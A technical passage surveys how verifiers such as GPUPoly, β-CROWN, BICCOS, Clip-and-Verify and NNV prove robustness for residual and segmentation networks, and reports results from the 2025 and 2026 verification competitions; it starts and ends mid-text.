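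Müller and colleagues intend their guarantee to hold for any order of operations. Szász and colleagues doubt that existing verifiers achieve this. They built networks with hidden misbehaviour that appears only with a particular precision or order of summation, and every verifier they tested, including the CPU version of DeepPoly, missed at least some of it. They did not test GPUPoly.

### Results on residual networks

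Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on six residual networks, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The candidates in the table are the images each network classified correctly. The looser method, CROWN-IBP, uses only intervals for the hidden units.

| Network | Units | Training | ε | Candidates | Proved by looser method | Proved by GPUPoly | GPUPoly's median time |
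|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Attacks only | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Attacks only | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

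On ResNet34, the largest network, GPUPoly proved 64% of the candidates robust, compared with 35% for the looser method, CROWN-IBP. The existing CROWN-IBP program did not accept these residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own version. It was as precise as the original, so the numbers of proofs can be compared fairly, but it lacked many of the original's optimisations, which makes comparing running times unfair. Their version took a median of 59 seconds on ResNet34.

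The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of units, yet GPUPoly took over 20,000 times as long on the one trained only against attacks as on the one trained with DiffAI. DiffAI training leaves few unstable ReLUs, so most backward passes stop early or never start. Training against attacks makes a network resist the changes that the attack finds, but doesn't keep its bounds tight. The DiffAI network was faster to verify even though its radius was almost 16 times as large, and a larger radius normally makes more ReLUs unstable.

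The faster verification comes with lower accuracy. The DiffAI version of ResNet18 classified 37.2% of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 82.3% for the other version. ResNet34 had a verified accuracy of 22.9%, below the 35.35% that Kaulen and colleagues later reached at the same radius by carefully tuning interval training.

For the networks trained only against attacks, the proofs cover very small changes. A radius of 1/500 is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so no other image in that format lies within the radius. Apart from the original image, the proofs cover only inputs with finer brightness values.

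Times also varied widely between images, which the medians don't show. On ResNet34, most images took milliseconds, but the plotted times reach about 15 seconds because early termination sometimes fails even on a DiffAI network. On the ResNet18 trained against attacks, nearly all images took between 300 and 500 seconds. At the median time, checking its 823 candidates would take about 91 hours.

Tests on smaller chains help separate the effects of the hardware and early termination. On a normally trained convolutional network with 88,000 units, DeepPoly took a median of 271 seconds on an ordinary processor and GPUPoly took 266 milliseconds, about 1,000 times less. On a DiffAI network with 230,000 units, the times were 309 seconds and 4.54 milliseconds, about 68,000 times less. Both programs verified the same number of images in each case.

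### Working within limited memory

When the coefficient matrix is too large for the graphics card, GPUPoly processes a group of rows at a time. This loses no precision, because the backward pass for one unit does not depend on the passes for other units in the same layer.

Zhong and colleagues' verifier, BBPoly, saves memory by giving up some precision. It runs on a CPU and divides a residual network into its residual blocks. After analysing a block, it stores linear bounds on the block's outputs in terms of its inputs and can discard the layers in between. Later backward passes cross the whole block in one step. A second version stores bounds directly in terms of the network's input, which reduced peak memory on ResNet18 from 20.6 GB to 11.4 GB.

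The second version took an average of 22 minutes per image on ResNet34 and proved 22 of 39 candidates robust at ε = 8/255. DeepPoly proved none of them within three hours each. The stored bounds are looser because BBPoly relaxes the ReLUs inside a block without accounting for how later layers combine the block's outputs, so some terms that would otherwise cancel remain. In a small example from Zhong and colleagues, the output range widens from [1, 5.5] to [1, 6].

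Another option is to use several graphics cards. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two large-model training techniques for auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, and tested them on two cards.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the cards. On a fully connected network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the peak memory per card from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, tight bounds on the hidden units would require the cards to exchange data at every step, so the program uses interval bounds for those units. With six layers, the final bounds differed from the single-card bounds by more than 700. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested tensor parallelism only on fully connected networks.

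Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights. Each card collects a layer's complete weights before processing it and deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide fully connected networks, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran this second technique on networks with merges, including two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The bounds were again identical, but peak memory per card barely changed, falling from 960 to 930 MB on the medium network and rising from 4,611 to 4,642 MB on the large one.

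The weights of the large network take up only about 95 MB, so splitting them between two cards could save at most about 1% of the total. The slopes that α-CROWN adjusts take up more than 4 GB, because the program keeps separate slopes for different bounds and, during branch and bound, for each case it is processing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide these slopes between the cards.

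## Splitting cases to finish the proof: residual classifiers in the verification competition

GPUPoly proved 229 of the 356 candidate images on ResNet34 robust and left the other 127 undecided. Each of those may have a counterexample, or its bounds may be too loose. Complete verifiers settle such cases with branch and bound. They pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two subproblems, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. The verifier discards a subproblem once its lower bound is positive and splits the others again. If no unstable ReLU is left and the bound is still negative, the verifier can construct a counterexample.

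### Splitting a residual block into two cases

The running example needs no splitting, because setting α to 1 already gives its exact range. A second ReLU in F changes that. Let

y = x − ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

For positive x, y is 0. As x decreases from 0 to −0.5, y also falls from 0 to −0.5, then rises back to 0 as x reaches −1. The exact range of y is −0.5 to 0.

For a lower bound on y, the backward pass uses the upper line of the first ReLU and the lower line of the second:

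y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 + 2α(−x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x − 0.5 − α.

The best slope, α = 0.25, gives y ≥ −0.75, so a single backward pass cannot prove that y > −0.6, even though this is true.

Now split on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and cancels the skip connection. This leaves y = 2ReLU(−x − 0.5), which is at least 0. If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and

y ≥ x + 2α(−x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x − α.

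With α = 0.5, the bound is −0.5, which is exact. The bounds in both cases are above −0.6, so the proof is complete. Part of the gain comes from using a different slope in each case (0 in the first and 0.5 in the second), whereas the single pass had to use one slope for both.

### Adding a split to the backward pass

Setting the ReLU to "on" or "off" is not enough by itself. In the original running example, y = x − ReLU(x), the off case leaves y = x with the condition x ≤ 0. Without that condition, the backward pass still maximises over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets an upper bound of 1, which is worse than the bound of 0 it had before the split with α = 1.

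A method called β-CROWN adds this condition through a multiplier. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive its rule as a special case of a more general theorem. In the example, −x is non-negative whenever x ≤ 0, so adding a non-negative multiple of −x to an upper bound keeps it valid:

y ≤ x + β(−x) = (1 − β)x.

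With β = 1, the upper bound is 0 again. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradient descent together with the slopes. Wong and Kolter's dual variables work the same way.

In this small example, the verifier could instead shrink the interval for x to [−1, 0]. But deep inside a network, x is a hidden unit that depends on many pixels, and the images for which x ≤ 0 generally do not form a box. The multiplier lets the verifier keep the original box and still use the condition x ≤ 0.

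Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound, and a is the coefficient of a ReLU's output when the backward pass reaches it. The coefficient of the ReLU's input is then

- a − β if the subproblem fixes the ReLU as on, and
- β if it fixes the ReLU as off.

ReLUs that the verifier has not split keep their usual upper and lower lines.

Splitting a ReLU just before a fork is especially useful. In the original residual design, the ReLU that ends one block feeds both branches of the next, and the backward pass adds the two branches' coefficients before it reaches that ReLU. If the skip connection contributes 1 and F contributes −0.4, then a = 0.6, and the new coefficient is 0.6 − β in the on case and β in the off case. One split makes the value exact in both branches, and one multiplier applies the sign condition to both, whereas splitting a ReLU inside F removes an approximation from F alone.

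### Cuts that help other subproblems

Ordinary branch and bound treats each subproblem separately, so a proof in one does not help with the others. Cutting planes, or cuts, are extra linear inequalities that all remaining subproblems can share. To write them, the verifier gives each unstable ReLU an indicator z, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The relaxation also allows any value in between, and a cut rules out some of these values without ruling out any counterexample.

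GCP-CROWN (2022) gets its cuts from a mixed integer programming solver, a general program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It gives each cut a non-negative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. A cut may involve units from several layers, and the backward pass changes the coefficient of each. The solver limits the method because it may find no cuts for a large network before time runs out.

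BICCOS, the method Zhou and colleagues introduce, gets cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs that turn ReLUs 1 and 3 off. Some inputs may well do this, but none of them is a counterexample. When searching for counterexamples, the verifier can therefore require

z_1 + z_3 ≥ 1.

This excludes z_1 = z_3 = 0.4, for example, which the relaxation would otherwise allow. In general, let P be the set of ReLUs that a proved subproblem fixed as on and N the set it fixed as off. The cut is

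Σ_{i in P} z_i − Σ_{i in N} z_i ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P.

Such a cut is often useless within the same search. If the verifier split ReLU 1 first, every subproblem on the other side of that split already has z_1 = 1 and satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts. It drops splits that seem to have contributed little to the proof, keeps those with a positive multiplier, and recomputes the bound. If turning off ReLU 3 is enough by itself to complete the proof for that subproblem, the cut becomes z_3 ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat ReLU 3 as on in every remaining subproblem.

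Short cuts are easiest to find in subproblems with few splits, so BICCOS explores the search tree level by level instead of following one path to the end. It can also build several shallow trees with different splits before the main search begins, and a cut from any of them is valid in all the others.

### Tightening the hidden bounds after a split

Most implementations compute the bounds on hidden units once, at the start, and improve only the output bound in each subproblem, because repeating the backward passes for the hidden units would take too long.

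The block with two ReLUs illustrates how much this can lose. The input of the second ReLU, −x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.25(1 − x). Without splitting, the best upper bound on y is 0.5, although y is never positive. Splitting on the sign of x does not help if the verifier keeps this line. If x ≥ 0, then

y ≤ 0.5(1 − x) + βx,

which is 0.5 at the best value, β = 0.5. If x ≤ 0, the bound is x + 0.5(1 − x) − βx, and the best value is again 0.5.

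Updating the hidden bound makes both cases exact. If x ≥ 0, the input of the second ReLU is at most −0.5, so the ReLU is off and y = 0. If x ≤ 0, the input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the ReLU's upper line becomes −0.5x, so y ≤ x − x = 0.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) developed two fast ways to do this in large networks. Both start from linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. If a subproblem requires a hidden unit to be at most 0, and the unit has a linear lower bound gᵀx + h, then every input x in the subproblem must satisfy gᵀx + h ≤ 0.

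Relaxed clipping uses this inequality to shrink the box of inputs. For example, if two pixels x_1 and x_2 lie between −1 and 1 and x_1 + x_2 ≤ −1, neither can be above 0. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden units on the smaller box. In an example with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable ReLUs, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while rerunning all the backward passes can take 10 seconds.

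Complete clipping uses the inequality directly instead of rounding it to a box. To find the smallest value of aᵀx + c over the allowed inputs, it adds β(gᵀx + h) and searches for the best β ≥ 0. If the box has centre x̂ and half-width ε_j for input j, the resulting lower bound is

(a + βg)ᵀx̂ − Σ_j |a_j + βg_j|ε_j + c + βh.

As a function of β, this is piecewise linear with a single peak, which may be flat. It bends only where some a_j + βg_j is zero, so the verifier can sort these points and find the maximum exactly. With several inequalities, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a general linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds per round, while complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy. For networks with many unstable units, the verifier applies complete clipping only to those that seem most important for the output.

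### Measured gains on residual networks

The cifar10-resnet benchmark has 72 robustness problems on residual networks for CIFAR-10. The cifar100 benchmark has 200 problems, 100 for each of two networks with eight residual blocks. The larger network has 19 convolutional layers and is almost identical to ResNet-18. The tinyimagenet benchmark has 200 problems for one network, also with eight residual blocks.

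The number of problems proved on cifar100 and tinyimagenet doesn't measure verified accuracy, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, removed images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. The team kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% in cifar100, to catch unsound verifiers.

The table shows how many problems Zhou and colleagues proved in their tests of Clip-and-Verify on the 2024 versions of cifar100 and tinyimagenet. The last row gives the most that a sound verifier could prove.

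| Method | cifar10-resnet | cifar100 | tinyimagenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| Clip-and-Verify with β-CROWN | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 72 | 168 | 157 |

On cifar10-resnet, ERAN proved 43 problems in the 2021 competition, on different hardware. β-CROWN proved 60, and the later additions raised this to 64. (A second table in the same paper gives 86.11% for Clip-and-Verify with β-CROWN, which is 62 problems instead of 63.) On cifar100, the additions reduced the number of undecided problems from 49 to 37. Clipping added seven proofs to β-CROWN's total there, and the cuts from BICCOS added two.

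BICCOS did slightly better in its own developers' tests, proving 125 problems on cifar100 and 140 on tinyimagenet. In the same tests, GCP-CROWN with cuts from the solver proved 119 and 134, no better than β-CROWN without cuts, which proved 119 and 135. The extra search trees did not help on these networks either, as BICCOS with them proved 123 problems on cifar100 and still 140 on tinyimagenet.

Clipping makes a larger difference when the network has few inputs and the verifier splits the input range instead of the ReLUs. This is common in stability proofs for control systems, which also involve merges. On one such benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, though the verifier proved the same 40 properties with or without clipping. On a harder quadrotor drone problem, α,β-CROWN finished in 29 hours with complete clipping but was still running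 after three days without clipping.

### Residual networks in the 2026 competition

The yearly competition tests independently developed verifiers on the same problems. Each team chooses one of several equally priced cloud machines, some with a graphics processor. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The time limit for cifar100 and tinyimagenet is 100 seconds per problem.

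A third benchmark with residual connections, yolo, has 72 problems on a small version of an object detector called YOLOv2. The network divides an image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five bounding boxes for each cell. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

The table gives the proofs and counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026. No tool found a counterexample on yolo. A dash means the tool does not appear in the results for that benchmark.

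| Tool | cifar100 | tinyimagenet | yolo |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 + 33 | 139 + 38 | 66 |
| vibecheck | 125 + 33 | 139 + 39 | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 + 33 | 100 + 36 | 64 |
| NNV | 93 + 12 | 80 + 10 | – |
| Bright | 89 + 33 | 104 + 36 | – |
| PyRAT | 88 + 31 | 75 + 35 | 50 |
| ACT | 35 + 14 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 0 + 33 | 0 + 35 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 + 32 | 0 + 35 | – |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 80% of cifar100 and 88.5% of tinyimagenet. Bright proved 193 properties of these residual networks, although its developers do not list such networks as supported. CORA also entered cifar100 and tinyimagenet but is missing from both sets of results, which leave out tools that timed out on every problem.

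Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately basic baseline that non-experts could also use. It first searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a ReLU. On cifar100 it found as many counterexamples as the winner, so a standard attack was enough to find those. But it proved no properties on cifar100 or tinyimagenet, where α,β-CROWN proved 266.

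This difference overstates the value of branch and bound. Plain CROWN was unlikely to succeed on these benchmarks, because their designers had removed the images it could verify. α-CROWN might have verified some of the rest, but SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and may have run out of time. Without one, auto_LiRPA failed to finish half of LeCates and Wu's cifar100 problems within three times the competition's time limit. Over all the regular benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

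The second-placed tool, vibecheck, scored 2,278.6 in total, against the winner's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". On tinyimagenet it beat α,β-CROWN by one counterexample. Wehbe and Bak are experienced in this field and also work on nnenum, so we can't infer from this result how well an AI agent would do without expert guidance.

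The 2026 version of nnenum, the first with "some support for residual connections", did not compete on cifar100, tinyimagenet or yolo. It solved all 60 problems in linearizenn, as it had in 2025. The property in linearizenn compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, which the competition's format could not express. The designers therefore added a skip connection that carries the input to the end of the network, where a linear layer does the comparison.

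### Wrong answers that the scores may miss

The organisers usually do not know the correct answer to a problem, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 they tightened the check on counterexamples by using fixed software to run the network on each one submitted and requiring the input to meet the original specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

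No answer from vibecheck counted as incorrect in 2026, but this does not prove that the program is sound, because a wrong proof can pass unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The soundnessbench benchmark addresses this by including counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. Its 60 problems use one plain network and one residual network. SuperSimple's attack found none of the hidden counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck 39. NeuralSAT gave eight answers that counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

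Results on vit, a benchmark of small image transformers with residual connections, are harder to check. Its designers removed most images with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go undetected. ACT proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it proved only 35 properties on cifar100, and ten of its answers on other benchmarks were counted as incorrect.

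The 2025 results contain a clearer conflict. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NNV proved 190 of the 200 properties in cifar100, which put it first on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200. These add up to 219, so the tools must have given opposite answers on at least 19 properties. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. In 2026, NNV proved 93 properties and found 12 counterexamples, and its numbers no longer contradict those of the other tools.

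The other leading tools all proved more on cifar100 in 2026 than in 2025:

| Tool | Proofs in 2025 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 127 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 | 104 |
| PyRAT | 61 | 88 |

Better methods are only one possible reason. The designers select the images at random, so the problems may have differed between the two years. PyRAT also moved to a machine with a graphics processor, which its previous machine lacked. NeuralSAT gave four incorrect answers on this benchmark in 2025 and none in 2026.

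### Testing the effect of skip connections

The competition results cannot show whether skip connections make a network harder to verify, because the designers choose how difficult each benchmark is. For example, one 2026 benchmark uses only versions of the CNN7 chain. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of it, compared with 80% of cifar100, but the designer had deliberately included many problems that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds. A fair test would be to train networks for the same task with and without skip connections, keep their size and accuracy similar, and verify both with the same tool.

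In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024), Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Inria compared networks with and without skip connections on a different kind of task. Compressed sensing means recovering a list of numbers from fewer measurements than there are numbers, which is possible when most of them are zero. The researchers trained networks to find which entries are non-zero. The network has one output for each entry, which should be positive if the entry is non-zero and negative if it is zero. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the values.

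Unlike image classification, this network's task has an exactly defined correct answer for every input. Bunel and colleagues could therefore prove that a network always solves the task for lists of up to 50 entries. The proof covers all lists with a given number of non-zero entries, each between a fixed minimum and 1.

The network first concatenates several scaled copies of the measurements. Fully connected ReLU layers follow, each with a skip connection from the first layer. Bunel and colleagues verify the network with backward linear bounds of the kind that auto_LiRPA computes, but the last step differs because the inputs do not form a box. Most entries must be exactly zero. Checking each pattern of non-zero entries separately would take too long, since there are already 2,118,760 ways to choose five entries out of 50.

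To minimise the linear bound, the verifier computes the least each entry could contribute if it were non-zero, then adds the smallest of these contributions, taking as many as there are non-zero entries. Suppose three entries have coefficients 3, −2 and 1, exactly two of them are non-zero, and non-zero values lie between 0.1 and 1. An entry with a positive coefficient contributes least at 0.1, and one with a negative coefficient contributes least at 1, so the smallest contributions are 0.3, −2 and 0.1. The two lowest add up to −1.9, which is the exact minimum of the linear function.

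Bunel and colleagues found skip connections "critical to the correctness of the neural network" in all but their easiest settings. A plausible reason is that these connections give every layer direct access to the measurements, so earlier layers do not have to pass them on. The finding concerns whether training produces a correct network, which must happen before correctness can be proved. It does not show whether a correct network with skip connections is easier or harder to verify than a correct one without them.

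## Segmentation networks in the NNV tool: star sets and statistical guarantees

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a verifier has many more outputs to bound than with an image classifier. A 128 × 128 image with 11 classes has 180,224 scores, according to *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV from VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt University research group that develops it. NNV, one of the tools in the competitions described above, passes a set of inputs through the network to obtain a set that contains every possible output for those inputs. It can compute this output set exactly or over-estimate it with less computation. For the largest segmentation networks, its developers now use random sampling, which gives a weaker guarantee.

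### Star sets

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as

{c + Va : Pa ≤ q}.

The vector c is the centre, and each column of the matrix V is a generator. The entries of the vector a are variables, and P and q express linear constraints on them. A zonotope is a star whose only constraints keep each variable between −1 and 1. The definition in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) allows any condition on a, but if the constraints are linear, a verifier can find the range of each value by solving linear programs.

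An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and generators are images, each with a height, a width and channels. For example, if one pixel of a photograph may become darker by up to five brightness steps, the centre is the photograph, the only generator has −1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, and the constraint on its coefficient a is 0 ≤ a ≤ 5.

A linear layer changes the centre and the generators but leaves the constraints alone:

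W(c + Va) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)a.

This step is exact, and *NNV* (2020) notes that it takes less work for stars than for general polyhedra. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier can add a new variable for the output, with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. In the running example, x = a_1 with −1 ≤ a_1 ≤ 1. The ReLU's output is a_2, with

a_2 ≥ 0, a_2 ≥ a_1 and a_2 ≤ (a_1 + 1)/2.

### Merging two stars

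Suppose two branches have the stars c_1 + V_1a and c_2 + V_2a, with the same variables a. Their sum is

(c_1 + c_2) + (V_1 + V_2)a,

so addition sums the centres and the generators. Concatenation stacks them instead:

[c_1; c_2] + [V_1; V_2]a.

In both cases the result keeps the constraints from both branches. If a ReLU in one branch has added a variable, the verifier first adds a matching column of zeros to the other branch, as with zonotopes.

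These rules are sound because a single choice of a gives both branches their true values. For any real input, we can set the input variables to match it and each ReLU's variable to the ReLU's true output. All the constraints then hold, and the branches' sum and concatenation are also correct.

In the running example, the generators are [1 0] for x and [0 1] for ReLU(x), so subtracting gives y = a_1 − a_2. Since a_2 ≥ a_1, y is at most 0, and since a_2 ≤ (a_1 + 1)/2, y is at least (a_1 − 1)/2, which is never below −1. The star therefore gives the exact range, −1 to 0, whereas the zonotope's upper bound was 0.5.

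Treating the branches as independent gives the second branch its own variables, a_1′ and a_2′, so y = a_1 − a_2′. The constraint a_2′ ≥ a_1′ still holds, but it no longer involves the x in the skip connection. With a_1 between −1 and 1 and a_2′ between 0 and 1, y ranges from −2 to 1, the same as with plain intervals.

Concatenation has the same problem. With shared variables, the possible pairs [x; ReLU(x)] form the triangle from the relaxation, which has an area of 0.5. With separate variables, they form a rectangle with an area of 2, which becomes the input set for the next linear layer.

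Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, describe both ways of concatenating stars. Their verifier is separate from NNV and uses stars for three-dimensional images. If the saved branch has k_1 generators and the later branch has k_2, sharing variables gives a star with k_2 generators, while renaming them gives k_1 + k_2. Renaming can still be faster when many generators contain only zeros, because the program can drop those first.

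The running example shows how this can go wrong. In the branch for ReLU(x), the output is a_2, so the generator for a_1 is zero. But a_1 still appears in the constraint a_2 ≥ a_1, which links the ReLU to the skip connection. If the program drops a_1 and renames a_2, the range of y is again −2 to 1.

Stuart and Duggirala tested their method on a U-Net that finds kidneys in medical scans reduced to 32 × 32 × 32 points. The network has about 460,000 ReLUs. Of 38 runs, 31 finished, taking from 44 minutes to over six days. Four did not finish within a week, and three ran out of memory. The longest completed run started with three variables, and unstable ReLUs increased the number to 1,118. The user chooses between two concatenation rules, but the results do not compare them and so do not show how much precision shared variables preserve on a real U-Net.

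### Exact, approximate and relaxed stars

NNV's exact method splits the set at each unstable ReLU into an on case and an off case, as in branch and bound, instead of adding a variable. At an addition, the verifier must combine each piece with the saved x and keep that piece's constraint. In the running example, the results are y = 0 for a_1 ≥ 0 and y = a_1 for a_1 ≤ 0, which together cover exactly −1 to 0. If both branches contain splits, the verifier must pair every piece from one with every piece from the other and drop the pairs whose constraints contradict each other. With n unstable ReLUs, there can be 2^n pieces.

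The approximate method, approx-star, uses the triangle and keeps a single star. It needs the lower and upper bounds of each ReLU's input, and finding both exactly takes two linear programs per ReLU. NNV first quickly estimates these bounds from the ranges of the variables alone, so some ReLUs don't need a linear program.

Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, let the user skip some of the remaining linear programs too, keeping the quick estimate for each one skipped. A relaxation factor sets the share to skip, from 0 (most precise) to 1 (fastest). *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains that a factor of 0 is the same as approx-star, and that a relaxed set always contains the approximate set, which contains the exact one.

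Skipping linear programs just after a merge can make the bounds much looser. In the earlier example with a second ReLU after the addition, z = ReLU(y), solving a linear program shows that y ≤ 0, so z is always 0. The quick estimate gives only the interval range for y, −2 to 1, so the upper line of the second ReLU is (y + 2)/3. The verifier can then show only that z is at most 2/3, even if it solves a linear program at the output.

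The relaxation's loss of precision varies widely in practice. Tumlin and colleagues tested a relaxation factor of 50% on chains. On 20 problems for aircraft collision avoidance, approx-star proved ten properties in an average of 0.69 seconds, and the relaxed version proved one in 0.30 seconds. The exact method proved eight and timed out on nine others. On 50 problems for networks trained by reinforcement learning, approx-star and the relaxed version each proved 32, and the relaxed version was almost twice as fast.

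Tumlin and colleagues also ran a relaxed method on MNIST-ResNet-8, a small residual network for handwritten digits. NNV proved all 25 test images robust at each radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and so did a commercial tool from MathWorks that uses DeepPoly. NNV's average time rose from 6 to 35 seconds as the radius grew, while the other tool stayed at about 10 seconds. The test confirms that NNV accepts residual additions. It does not show how tight NNV's bounds are at an addition, because both tools proved every case, and the paper does not give NNV's merge rule.

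### Small segmentation networks without merges

Tran and colleagues were the first to verify the robustness of segmentation networks. For each pixel, the verifier finds every class that could have the highest score. If the only such class is the original one, the pixel is robust. If the original class is not among them, the pixel is non-robust, because its class changes for every image in the set. Otherwise the pixel is "unknown", which can mean either that the bounds are loose or that some images in the set really do change its class. (If the set includes the original image, no pixel can be non-robust in this sense.)

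The main measure is the robustness value, the percentage of pixels that the verifier proves robust. Robustness sensitivity is the number of pixels not proven robust divided by the number of attacked pixels. Robust intersection-over-union compares the area of each class before and after the attack.

*Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023) works through a 4 × 4 image with three pixels of the digit 1 and 13 of background. The attack changes two pixels slightly, and two background pixels are then labelled 7. The robustness value is 14/16, or 87.5%, and the sensitivity is 2/2 = 1. The digit keeps its whole area, the background keeps 11/13, and class 7 has no overlap with the original. The average of 1, 11/13 and 0 is about 0.62, so when a new class appears, this average falls much further than the robustness value.

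Tran and colleagues tested their method on M2NIST, whose 64 × 84 images contain several handwritten digits. The best networks used average pooling to shrink the image, transposed convolutions to enlarge it, and few ReLU layers. They were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. One likely reason is that average pooling and transposed convolutions are linear, so stars pass through them exactly. The relaxation also considerably reduced verification time for networks where ReLU layers took up most of the analysis.

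None of the networks Pal and colleagues list has a merge layer. Their benchmark has three networks for single digits and five for M2NIST, and five of these eight come from the 2021 study. All are chains of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and normalisation, some with transposed convolutions. The encoder-decoder networks shrink and enlarge the image like a U-Net, but have no skip connections to carry detail from the encoder to the decoder. The benchmark therefore tests how a verifier handles many outputs and layers that enlarge the image, but not how it handles concatenation.

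The measured robustness is high, but the changes tested were very small. Pal and colleagues ran approx-star on the three single-digit networks with 100 images, darkening up to five bright pixels by one brightness step. The average robustness value stayed above 99.98%, so on average approx-star failed to prove robustness for less than one of the 784 pixels. The average robust intersection-over-union stayed above 0.97.

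### Bounding the outputs by sampling

Star sets soon become too large for full-size segmentation networks. For a layer with 64 channels of 512 × 512 positions and an attack on 15,726 pixels, the generators would have about 264 billion entries, or roughly a terabyte at four bytes each, before any ReLU adds a variable.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, tried NNV's star sets and α,β-CROWN on three large segmentation networks, two of them U-Nets. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of graphics memory. Hashemi and colleagues therefore developed a method that only runs the network on random inputs and does not analyse its layers, so additions and concatenations cannot loosen its bounds.

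The method uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns the errors seen in a sample into a bound on future errors. The basic version works as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the allowed inputs, such as the uniform distribution.
2. Run the network on a first group of random inputs. For each output k, record the average c_k and the largest distance from it, τ_k.
3. Run the network on a second group of m random inputs. Give each one the score R = max over k of |y_k − c_k|/τ_k.
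4. Sort the scores and take the one with rank ℓ, R_ℓ.
5. Report the range c_k − τ_kR_ℓ to c_k + τ_kR_ℓ for every output k.

The score of a new random input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 scores, so it is at most R_ℓ with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1). For example, if m = 99 and R_ℓ is the largest of the 99 scores (ℓ = 99), the probability is at least 99%.

When the single score is at most R_ℓ, all the outputs are in their ranges at once. If the pixels were instead treated separately, and each of the 262,144 kept its class with a probability of 99%, adding up the failure probabilities would give no useful guarantee for the whole image.

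### What 0.99 and 0.99 mean

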